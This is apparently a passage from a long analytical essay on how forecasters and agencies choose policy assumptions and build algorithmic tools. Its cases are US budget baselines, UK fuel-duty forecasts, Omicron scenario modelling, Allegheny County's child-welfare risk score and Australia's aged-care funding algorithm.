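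The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, considered current law the more appropriate baseline. It also pointed out that a current-law estimate has a weakness, because it assumes the 2025 bill's new temporary provisions will end on schedule. CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* puts the added debt at $3.94 trillion, including $690 billion of interest, and at $5 trillion or more if Congress makes the temporary provisions permanent. Using a current-law baseline therefore gives politicians a reason to write end dates that they do not expect to keep.

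Either baseline is defensible if Congress keeps to it, but switching baselines between the two votes is much harder to defend. Some Republicans objected too. In *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1*, Schweikert (2025) proposed that the House require current-law estimates for the tax title. But the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, and Trump signed it on 4 July. CBO's final estimate was that the enacted law would add just under $3.4 trillion to deficits on the current-law baseline, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

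### Britain's postponed fuel-duty rises

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the British government, cannot choose its baseline, because legislation requires it to reflect only current government policy. Despite the similar name, this is closer to the American current-law baseline than to the current-policy one, because it covers what ministers say they will do, including tax rises they have announced for later years.

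Fuel duty, a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel, shows how stated policy can differ from what the government does. Under the stated policy, the duty rises every year with the Retail Prices Index, a measure of inflation, but the government has not raised it since 2011. In March 2022 it cut the duty by 5p a litre, to 52.95p, and called the cut temporary.

In November 2025 the government planned to remove the 5p cut in fuel duty in three steps: 1p in September 2026, 2p in December 2026 and 2p in March 2027 (Lewis, *The withdrawal of the cut in fuel duty*). Annual rises with inflation were to resume in April 2027 (Business Motoring, *Fuel duty freeze confirmed as Reeves retains 5p cut*, 2025). In May 2026 ministers postponed the first step until January 2027, and in the October Budget they postponed it again, until July. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with that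 Budget, reports five delays.

The latest forecast assumes that the whole cut ends and the rise for inflation takes effect on 1 July 2027. The duty would increase by 14%, from 52.95p to 60.59p a litre. Including value added tax at 20%, drivers would pay about 9p a litre more.

This assumption matters for the government's main fiscal rule, which requires tax and other revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The amount by which a forecast meets the rule is called headroom, and chancellors treat it as a measure of what they can afford. In October 2026 it was £14.5 billion, which Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026) and others rounded up.

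| Forecast headroom in 2029–30 | Main rule | Rule on falling net liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October 2026 Budget's measures | £12.5 billion | £21.8 billion |
| After the Budget's measures | £14.5 billion | £24.4 billion |
| After the measures, if fuel duty stays frozen | £10.2 billion | £20.3 billion |

The planned fuel-duty rises account for £4.3 billion, or about 30%, of the headroom under the main rule. All the measures in the Budget added only £2 billion to it. If the OBR had assumed another freeze, the Chancellor would have announced less headroom after his Budget than he had before it.

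£4.3 billion is small compared with typical forecast errors. Since 2010, the median difference between the OBR's forecasts three years ahead and the outcome has been £34 billion. But surprises in growth or interest rates can move borrowing either way, whereas fuel-duty receipts have consistently fallen short of forecast, largely because the forecasts assumed planned rises that did not happen. The OBR estimates the total cost of the freezes and the 5p cut at £139 billion from 2010–11 to 2027–28, compared with the stated policy.

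The OBR has a good reason to follow the stated policy anyway. If its officials assumed another freeze, they would be predicting that ministers will break a commitment, and they would have to decide which other commitments to disbelieve. Their forecast could also no longer be used to test whether the government's announced plans add up. The OBR knows that policy usually changes after a forecast, which its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes as "the rule rather than the exception". It publishes the headroom without the fuel-duty rises in the same table as the official figure.

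The government both benefits from the assumption and controls it. By announcing a future rise, ministers increase the headroom in today's forecast, and they can cancel the rise when the date approaches. They may announce rises in good faith and then lose their nerve when petrol prices go up, but the incentive exists either way. It also applies to other temporary measures, such as a limit in the rules for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, which has just received its tenth one-year extension.

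Ministers also influence what the forecast leaves out. When they announce an ambition, the OBR asks the Treasury whether it is firm policy, and excludes it if the Treasury says no. The October forecast does not yet include the cost of a planned National Care Service, for which the OBR cites an earlier estimate of between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year, depending on the design. The OBR has no sensible figure to enter until the service is designed. Even so, the headroom figure includes the revenue from a tax rise that governments keep postponing, but not the cost of a service that this government says it will create.

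### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant of the coronavirus spread, British epidemiologists had to assume which policies would be in place over the next few weeks. Infections in England were doubling about every two days, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2021). At that rate they grow more than elevenfold in a week. SAGE was the group of scientists that advised ministers in emergencies, and its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, brought together results from several universities.

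*Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021) projected the epidemic under 13 possible policies, without trying to predict what ministers would decide. One policy was to keep the rules then in force in England, known as Plan B, which included masks in many indoor places and advice to work from home. The other 12 involved a return to the restrictions of April 2021, known as Step 2, when pubs could serve customers only outdoors. These 12 combined two start dates, three end dates, and either the full effect of the restrictions or half of it.

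A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) presented similar comparisons under the heading "Requested control measures". In most of its model runs, measures starting on 28 December would come too late to change the course of the epidemic much, so the results did not simply favour a lockdown.

The dispute was about a different assumption, how severe the disease was. An early LSHTM paper, *Modelling the potential consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* (2021), went to SAGE on 16 December. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan noticed that all the paper's scenarios, including the optimistic ones, treated Omicron as no less dangerous than earlier variants. Fraser Nelson, editor of the British political magazine The Spectator, raised this with Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, and published the exchange as *My Twitter conversation with the chairman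 of the Sage Covid modelling committee* (2021).

Medley replied that "decision-makers are only interested in scenarios where decisions have to be made", according to City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*. He added that modellers "model what we are asked to model". Critics took this as an admission that the government had asked for pessimistic scenarios.

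His reasoning works if ministers have already decided to act and are choosing between half and full restrictions, since a scenario in which nobody needs restrictions would help them little. But they need that scenario if they are deciding whether to act at all. Suppose restrictions do 10 units of harm whatever happens, and prevent 40 units if the variant is severe but only 4 if it is mild. A minister who sees only the severe case will always impose them, although they are justified only if the chance of a severe variant is above one in six. As with the thresholds for home visits, ministers need a probability to apply this one, and a set of scenarios does not provide it by itself.

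The criticism that official modelling ignored a mild Omicron is true of the early LSHTM paper but not of all the work. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19* (2021) gave ministers runs by the Warwick group that assumed Omicron was 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing.

Most people saw the SAGE papers' results as a range of deaths, which The Spectator summarised as between 200 and 6,000 a day, depending on how many restrictions the government added. The upper figure was never a likely outcome, though it is easy to read as a prediction. Ministers were unlikely to keep the same rules while deaths climbed into the thousands, and many people would have stayed at home without being told to. A scenario with a fixed policy becomes less realistic as its results get worse. SPI-M-O knew about the risk of misreading, and the page for its *Medium-term projections* (2021),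 a separate series, carried the warning that "these are not forecasts or predictions".

In a joint article answering their critics, Medley and other members of the group wrote that the worst case often gets the most attention, although it is only one of many possible futures. They added that ministers also weigh effects on the economy and on people's lives, which the group did not model. They expected better data to narrow the range, particularly for severity, but policymakers had preferred uncertain results immediately to more precise ones weeks later, when it might be too late to act.

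England kept Plan B and added no further restrictions, and daily deaths peaked in the low hundreds. The scenarios that assumed Plan B can be fairly compared with this outcome because England followed the policy they assumed. The highest of them were far too pessimistic, so the error must lie in their other assumptions, such as severity, immunity or how cautiously people behaved. Running these scenarios was reasonable in mid-December, when nobody could rule out a severe variant, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as the most likely course of events.

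### Who may choose the assumed policy

Forecasters can clearly state an assumption they did not choose. CBO did not choose the Senate's baseline, the OBR is no more convinced than other people that fuel duty will rise, and the Warwick modellers did not decide which restrictions ministers would consider. A careful reader could find the assumption in all three cases. Disclosure lets such a reader correct for it, as the OBR's extra line on fuel duty does, but it does not show whether the right person made the choice.

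Graham's authority came from a resolution that both chambers had passed, and unlike CBO's economists, he answers to voters. The objection to his choice is that he used it to judge his own party's bill after the contents were known. British ministers similarly state the policies that determine their own headroom. Even an imperfect rule would avoid much of this problem if the legislature adopted it in advance and applied it to every bill. Legislators could later change the rule for future bills and restate the cost of earlier ones on the new basis.

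Forecasters bound by fixed rules also need a way to publish other estimates, because some rules will produce figures that nobody believes. In Washington, Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO how the tax title would score against the current-law baseline, and Swagel answered within two days of the bill's publication. In Britain, the OBR publishes its alternative for fuel duty without being asked. Either arrangement stops the person who sets the official assumption from also controlling which other estimates the public can see.

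For an epidemic, ministers should say which restrictions they would consider, since only they know what they are prepared to impose. Scientists should choose the range of severity, because that is a question of evidence, and they should include mild outcomes unless the data rule them out. Medley remarked that modellers model what they are asked to model. That is reassuring if he meant the restrictions, but it would be worrying if he also meant the severity of the disease. Publishing the government's written request alongside the results would show whether he meant both.

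## A child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool gives each reported family a risk score from 1 to 20. Parents may not know about the tool, whereas ministers who read an epidemic scenario know that a model produced it and can ask about its assumptions. The tool's designers had to decide whose risk the score represents and which parts of a family's past count towards it.

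### From a phone call to a score

The county's hotline receives about 15,000 reports a year and staff investigate about half, according to the county's head of analytics, Alex Jutca, in Statecraft's *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The score affects only the other reports, where call screeners decide whether to investigate. Most of these concern less severe neglect, truancy or parents' drug use.

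Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's records in several county systems but had little guidance on how to weigh them. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that screeners investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and turned away 27% of the highest-risk ones. Those figures depend on how risk is defined, which is one of the points in dispute.

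A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology won a competition to build the tool. The team started with nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and about 800 candidate features, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The features included earlier reports about the family, jail and juvenile-probation records, mental-health treatment and public benefits. The second version of the tool calculated a probability from these features by logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The team used a variant called LASSO, which sets a feature's weight to zero if the feature adds little to the prediction.

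The model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

To turn the probabilities into scores, the developers ranked the children in their test data by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. A child who scores 20 has a predicted probability as high as those of the top 5% of children in the test data. Courts later remove fewer than half of the children who score 20 from their homes, although the score is easy to misread as meaning that removal is likely.

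County policies called protocols then tie the scores to actions.

| Protocol | When it applies | Default |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | At least one child scores 18 to 20, and at least one is under 16 | Investigate |
| Low risk | Every child scores 12 or less and is at least 7 years old | Do not investigate |
| None | All other reports | The screener decides |

Under the high-risk and low-risk protocols, the screener sees a label instead of the numerical score. Supervisors can override the default decision under either protocol, and in an early study they overrode about a quarter of the default decisions to investigate. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score.

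The cut-offs and age limits are policy choices, and the county has treated them that way, publishing them and changing them several times. But readers can't infer from a cut-off on a ranking alone how bad the county considers a missed child compared with a needless visit. They could if the cut-off were on a calibrated probability.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

No agency has a complete record of which children suffer neglect, so the developers needed a substitute. Jutca defends removal from the home as a solid indicator because a judge has to order it. He adds that the county compared the model's predictions with hospital visits for injuries consistent with maltreatment and found them highly correlated.

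This problem resembles the one with the hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness. Removal records how an institution responded to a family, and institutions may respond differently to families in equal danger. If caseworkers and judges in 2012 removed children more readily from poor homes, an accurate forecast of removal would reproduce that tendency. The hospital comparison is good evidence that children with high scores are generally at greater risk of injury, but it does not show that two children with the same score are in equal danger regardless of background.

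The tool also creates a feedback loop. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and removals usually begin with an investigation, so the tool helps cause the removals that developers use to train and test later versions.

### One score for the whole household

In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues published an audit of the tool, which they summarise in the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*. They argue that the developers made policy choices that appeared to be technical decisions. For example, the developers had described one threshold for selecting features as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error".

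The model produces a separate probability for each child, but the screener sees only one result per report. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report concerns the five-year-old. The developers could have shown the screener any of the following:

| Rule | What the screener sees |
|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 |
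| The score of the child in the report | 5 |
| The highest score | 18 |
| The county's protocol | "High risk", with no number |

The county's rule makes investigation the default here because one child scores 18 and at least one is under age 16. If the screener saw only the five-year-old's score, this default would not apply. All of these displays are factually accurate, so choosing between them is a policy choice.

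Taking the highest score also gives large families higher scores. The scale is set so that about 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of having at least one child who scores that high. Siblings share much of their history, so the real increase over 15% is smaller.

The protocol labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk when the auditors applied it to the county's data. The score distributions for Black children and other children were much closer, except at scores of 1 and 20. Family size does not explain the difference between households, since Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size.

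The county has a reasonable argument for a household score. Its staff had to assess every child on a report long before the tool existed, and in its documents the county describes the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary". An investigator who visits will meet all the children, and ignoring a teenager in danger because the caller mentioned a younger sibling would be hard to defend. But Jutca himself gives the example of a young person who scores high because of a risk of juvenile probation, with no sign of maltreatment at home. A screener who sees only "high risk" cannot tell which child produced the label. Showing all three scores would let the screener see the teenager's risk and identify which child scored high, though the screen would be slightly busier.

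### Records that barely change the accuracy

The auditors also retrained the model without certain features and judged the result by the measure its developers had used, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

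Removing juvenile-probation records lowered the model's AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one case with the predicted outcome and one without, the model would rank two fewer correctly. Among families with a probation history, dropping the records would also have reduced the share labelled high risk by more than 10%. The auditors consider this a case of model multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently.

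This result removes the easiest defence of the records, which is that an accurate model needs them. The records could still be useful, because the AUC averages over the whole ranking, while the high-risk protocol depends on the top of it. Someone who wanted to keep them could try to show that they help the model identify more endangered children near the cut-off at 18. The county's elected leaders should decide whether that gain would justify extra suspicion of families who have already dealt with the courts.

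### A past that never expires

Some features, which the auditors call "ever in" features, record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who was on probation at 15 can still add to the family's score at 35, and time in jail counts even if it did not lead to a conviction. Enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, is enough on its own to count.

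| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for a listed public benefit | 97% | 80% |

These marks are permanent, unlike the old missed court dates that the pretrial tool disregards. The household rule makes this worse, because a report that includes more people is more likely to include someone with a record.

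Dropping the "ever in" features again had a tiny effect on accuracy, leaving an AUC of 0.737. Among reports with five or more individual records, the protocol with those features recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Dropping them reduced that gap by about a tenth, from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Letting people outgrow their past is therefore a stronger reason to drop the features than racial equality. The county could also let each record expire after a fixed number of years, so that the score would still use recent history but older records would stop counting against families.

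### Limits of the audit

The auditors analysed the version in use in July 2021, which they call 2.1, using training data from 2010 to 2014 that differed slightly from the developers' own. By the time they published, the county had moved to a third version. They believed it shared several of the same design choices but had no training data to test it with. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication.

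Their 33% and 20% are the rates at which the protocol would have assigned the label, and staff can depart from it. The percentages also don't show that the label was wrong more often for Black households. Showing that would require a reliable record of which children were in danger, and the auditors had only records of removals. The data used to train and test the model came from reports that the county had investigated, so the AUC doesn't measure the model's performance on families whom screeners turned away. The auditors acknowledge the feedback loop and decline to say whether the tool is fair.

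### The county's defence

County officials compare the tool with the screeners' unaided judgement, which could be inconsistent and biased too. Before launch, they commissioned an ethics review from Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a scholar of child welfare. The reviewers found the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and thought that failing to use the most accurate method would also raise ethical problems. This is a good reason to use some model, but only a weak reason to prefer one with an AUC of 0.739 to one with 0.737.

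The county was also unusually open about the tool, more so than most private companies would have been. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) includes an appendix on the developers' choices and another that lists the weighted variables. The county also gave the auditors the data and weights they needed to make their criticisms.

Publishing the choices did not make them clear to everyone who used the tool or was subject to it. The department's research summary cites 2022 interviews in which screeners did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's claim to have consulted the community through meetings, six of them specifically about the project. To reassure people about privacy, presenters said that the tool used only data the county already held, but this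 left open how long an old jail record should count against a parent. The paper's list of outsiders named in the county's process evaluation includes service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family-court judge, but no parents who had been through an investigation.

### Effects on investigations and racial gaps

Apart from the audits of how the model sorts families, evaluators have studied what happened after staff began to use it, and several found improvements. A Stanford team found that investigations became less common for low-scoring children and more common for high-scoring ones, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%. But it also fell by 18.4% among abuse reports, where the score plays no part,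 so other changes in the county probably explain most of the drop.

The county's summary also says that the racial gap in removals disappeared. Its table does not mark that result as statistically significant, and the period studied included the first year of the coronavirus pandemic.

The most detailed study of race is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. When scores were later calculated for these reports, the gap among those with the same score was still 6 points, which suggests that the screeners' judgement had contributed to it. The tool narrowed the overall gap in investigations by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7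 points, or 48%. To separate the tool's effect on removals from other trends, the study used abuse reports as a comparison group.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool, so readers may want independent confirmation. In its 2024 summary, the county reports that the removal gap fell by 73%, but that figure comes from an earlier draft, and the journal version is the one to use. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) concluded instead that introducing the tool had not affected disparities. They also found that staff using the tool produced much smaller disparities than the algorithm would have alone.

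The audit and the favourable evaluations can both be right, because the protocol can label Black households high risk more often than others while the decisions it influences can still be more equal than the ones screeners made before. The before-and-after comparison matters more for a county choosing between this tool and none, but once a county has decided to use a model, the relevant comparison is with a better version of it.

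*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examined a period when a technical fault caused screeners to see some wrong scores. Their decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, better than the wrong ones, so they evidently used other information about the families rather than simply obeying the score.

### Trials of similar tools

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of before-and-after studies. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial in Colorado with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, built by Vaithianathan's group, that predicted a child's removal from home. The teams had no protocol for using the score.

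Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. This is the best available answer to doubts about removal as a target, because hospital records do not depend on the child-welfare agency's decisions. The teams seem to have used the score as a prompt to consider what had changed in a family. They did not uniformly investigate high-scoring children more often. Black children made up 4% of the sample, so the trial provides little evidence about racial gaps in Allegheny County, where more than half of reports involve a Black child.

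Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the teams had been required to investigate families above a certain score, and found that leaving the decision to staff probably worked better. That counts against Allegheny County's high-risk default, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps there narrowed mostly among the high-scoring reports to which the default applies. Weakening the default might protect children better but reverse some of that narrowing. No study has tested this in Allegheny County.

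In a trial covering 4,752 children's cases over 14 months, supervisors in Northampton County received a score alongside the usual records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Fewer reports are encouraging, but more placements are a benefit only if those children were better off away from home. If a county trains its model on removals, more placements would also make the high scores look more accurate.

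These trials compared having a score with having none. They did not test the effect of including juvenile-probation records, or of using a household maximum instead of separate scores for each child, so a county could accept all their results and still change those parts of the design.

### Disability and the federal inquiry

The version the auditors examined also used records of behavioural-health treatment, which covers mental illness and addiction. They found pairs of cases with identical features except that the alleged perpetrator in one had such a record. The record added between zero and three points to the score. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, which triggers the high-risk protocol. The county has these records only for people who used public services, so a parent who pays for private therapy usually doesn't appear in them.

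In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that federal civil-rights lawyers were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities (*Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn. Two sources said the department's lawyers had urged them to do so, according to the version published by WESA (2023), a local radio station. A Justice Department spokesman declined to comment to the Associated Press.

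*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy group's article and a weak source, says that the inquiry is still open and had produced no public findings by July 2026. Whether it is still open is hard to confirm, because the department would not discuss it. The county's website still describes the tool as in use.

The same article describes a $6 million federal programme to help child-welfare agencies test predictive analytics, including tools for hotline decisions. The government expected to announce up to ten grants around the end of September 2026.

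## The algorithm that sets home-care funding in Australia

Australian assessors who visit older people at home cannot overrule the care funding that an algorithm calculates from their answers, even when they think the result is clinically wrong. Supervisors in Allegheny County, by contrast, can overrule the screening protocol. The Australian restriction took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act and a new programme, Support at Home. The programme pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and physiotherapy so that older people can stay in their own homes.

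### From an interview to a yearly budget

Assessors work for organisations that hold five-year government contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). An assessor talks with the applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The IAT includes 11 clinically validated tests, including tests of memory, mobility and depression, and the assessor uses the relevant ones.

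Two algorithms then process the answers. The first assigns the applicant to one of eight funding levels, which range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. According to Aged Care Decisions, a commercial advice site, the level sets a quarterly budget that the person and their provider divide among approved services. The first algorithm can also direct people with lighter needs to a more basic programme, or classify them as ineligible for continuing help. The second assigns a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits for the money.

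The funding algorithm has three layers, according to talking points that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. Joan, an invented applicant, is 84 and has begun to forget things. She can't shower safely on her own, so her husband helps her every morning. The first layer covers her functional abilities, such as washing. The second covers how well her needs are already met, so her husband's help would count here. The third covers "compounding factors", which make life more complex for her than for others with the same abilities and help. Her memory loss might be one of them.

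The second layer involves a policy choice about whether help from Joan's husband should lower her level. If it does, the government saves money because he works unpaid, but if it doesn't, a couple who cope fairly well may receive as much as a widow who has nobody.

The Aged Care Rules, which have the force of law, set out the first two layers. They leave out the third, a set of regression equations that give each factor a weight, so Joan's family could not have worked out her level from the Rules. In October 2025 an official wrote in one of the released emails that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for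 Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, because regression equations are easy to examine but the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

### Expert opinion as the target

The department built the algorithm with data from 22,002 assessments collected in a three-month trial starting in April 2023. Experts used the answers to estimate how much support each person would need, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The algorithm was therefore built to predict expert opinion about need.

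This target is defensible because experts can allow for help that a person needed but never got. The hospital software that predicted spending understated the needs of patients who had received too little care, and a formula fitted to past hours of home care could have done the same. But experts disagree with one another, and Open Forum points out that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people later use or what happens to them. The department could have followed the trial participants to see who fell, went to hospital or moved into a nursing home.

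The same article argues that errors in the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, which is only partly right. If each test were correct 95% of the time and Joan took all 11, the chance of at least one wrong result would be about 43%. But assessors use only some of the tests, a wrong result may not change the level, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction would be more serious, for example if several tests missed early dementia in people who hide it well.

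Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the department, mainly judged whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting the funding directly. The consultants thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before using it to set funding. They did not examine whether it would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They also noted that the depression test and the two incontinence tests had each been taken by fewer than 3% of participants, or fewer than 660 people. Most participants probably did not meet the criteria for those tests, but the department still had few cases from which to learn how much support people with those conditions need.

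Officials acknowledged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch, according to Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service. The department told the Ombudsman about the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed later changes. Both accounts can be true if the department tested the questions but not the finished algorithm that sets funding. The Ombudsman similarly concluded that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

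### Cut-offs and the order of the queue

Somebody also had to decide where each level ends and how much money comes with it. There are eight levels, and moving up one adds an average of about A$9,600 a year. Suppose Joan scores 59 on an invented 100-point scale, her neighbour scores 61, and the cut-off is 60. Two experts could easily differ by more than two points on either woman's score, but the neighbour would receive thousands of dollars more every year. Adding levels makes each step smaller but puts more people close to a boundary.

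The cut-offs also affect how many people a fixed budget can cover. With A$3 billion a year, a government can give 100,000 people an average of A$30,000. If it lowers the cut-offs and the average rises to A$33,000, the same money covers about 91,000 people. Research on frailty can inform where to set the cut-offs, but it cannot show whether giving each person more help is worth covering fewer people.

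People who knew the old programme can misread the new level numbers, because the old programme had four levels and the new one has eight. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who was reassessed from Level 3 of four to Level 3 of eight, with what the petitioner calls a fraction of the support. This is only one family's account.

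Applicants wait first for an assessment and then for funding. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting to be assessed, according to the ANAO. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the government had already approved for them, while over 390,000 had ongoing packages, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

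While packages are scarce, moving Joan up the second queue moves somebody else down. A ranking could favour the people in the worst condition, those who have waited longest, or those whom early help would benefit most, but these aims can conflict. A few hours of help a week might keep a slightly frail man out of a nursing home for years, while someone much more ill needs a large package immediately. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, a French summary of the Ombudsman's report, describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. An assessment of someone like her may be out of date before the funding arrives.

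### How assessors lost the override

Before the change, assessors had a matrix of levels and descriptions to help them identify a client's needs. The *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024), from what was then the Department of Health and Aged Care, presented the matrix as an aid to clinicians using their own expertise. The new system kept an override button but restricted what assessors could use it for.

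| What the assessor wants to recommend | Override allowed? |
|---|---|
| A different level of ongoing home support | No |
| Restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care | Yes |
| Residential care | Yes, unless the assessor also recommends ongoing home support |

The released emails show that officials were working on the restriction at least 18 days before the launch. On 14 October 2025 Rachel Blackwood, who headed the branch responsible for assessments, sent a colleague a message titled "Dot points on override" and marked it high importance. In it, she explained that under the new Act, funding levels had to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. A draft announcement dated 16 October told assessors not to use the override to move someone between levels, for example from Level 3 to Level 4. On 20 October officials were still discussing example cases. The department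 blacked out much of that exchange as legal advice or internal deliberation, so the papers do not show who decided on the restriction or whether anyone argued against it.

Officials prepared to telephone the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. Their script said that the department had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm. One of the questions they expected was blunter, beginning "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Officials planned to monitor overrides and to raise improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts.

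It is less certain how much the aged care minister, Sam Rae, knew. The petition says the department warned him three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the algorithm. It cites emails released under freedom of information, but a campaign petition is a weak source for what they contain.

The department attributed the restriction to section 81-10 of the Rules, which prescribes the criteria for each level and allows no other result. But the government had written the Rules and could have included an exception. The loss of the override may have been partly a drafting accident. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them. Intended or not, the restriction moved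 the final decision from the person who had met the applicant to the people who had designed the formula.

### Consistency and rationing

The department's main argument for the algorithm is consistency. People with similar needs should receive similar funding, but two assessors using their own judgement may place the same person at different levels. Families who argue well could also get more funding than those who don't. The department also says that money for aged care is limited. If assessors used an override mostly to raise people's levels, the programme would cost more or the queue would grow.

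These are good reasons to limit discretion, and the earlier cases show that people do not always use it well. Hospital doctors who could depart from the spending-based ranking corrected little of its bias. But in Colorado, leaving child-welfare decisions to staff who saw a risk score probably worked better than a fixed cut-off would have.

The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that in April 2026 the department attributed inappropriate results to the assessors. If the department is right, much of the variation that the algorithm was supposed to remove still comes from the interview. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked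 whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications and had not enforced the quality controls in their contracts. Doing both would make assessments more consistent without preventing anyone from correcting a bad result.

A formula can also be consistently wrong. If it gives too little weight to a rare condition, everyone with that condition gets too little funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The override could have helped reveal such errors, because the software prompts assessors for a reason each time they use it. By forbidding changes to the funding level, the department lost an easy way to record where experienced clinicians thought the formula was failing.

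The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the system, agrees that the algorithm is meant to make assessments consistent. But she wrote in her July submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that many of the programme's features, including the fees people pay towards their care and the paperwork for equipment and home modifications, also work as "mechanisms for rationing access and limiting Commonwealth expenditure". She thought that these features had legitimate aims but that together they often delayed or deterred care, and that people could decline as a result and end up in hospitals and nursing homes.

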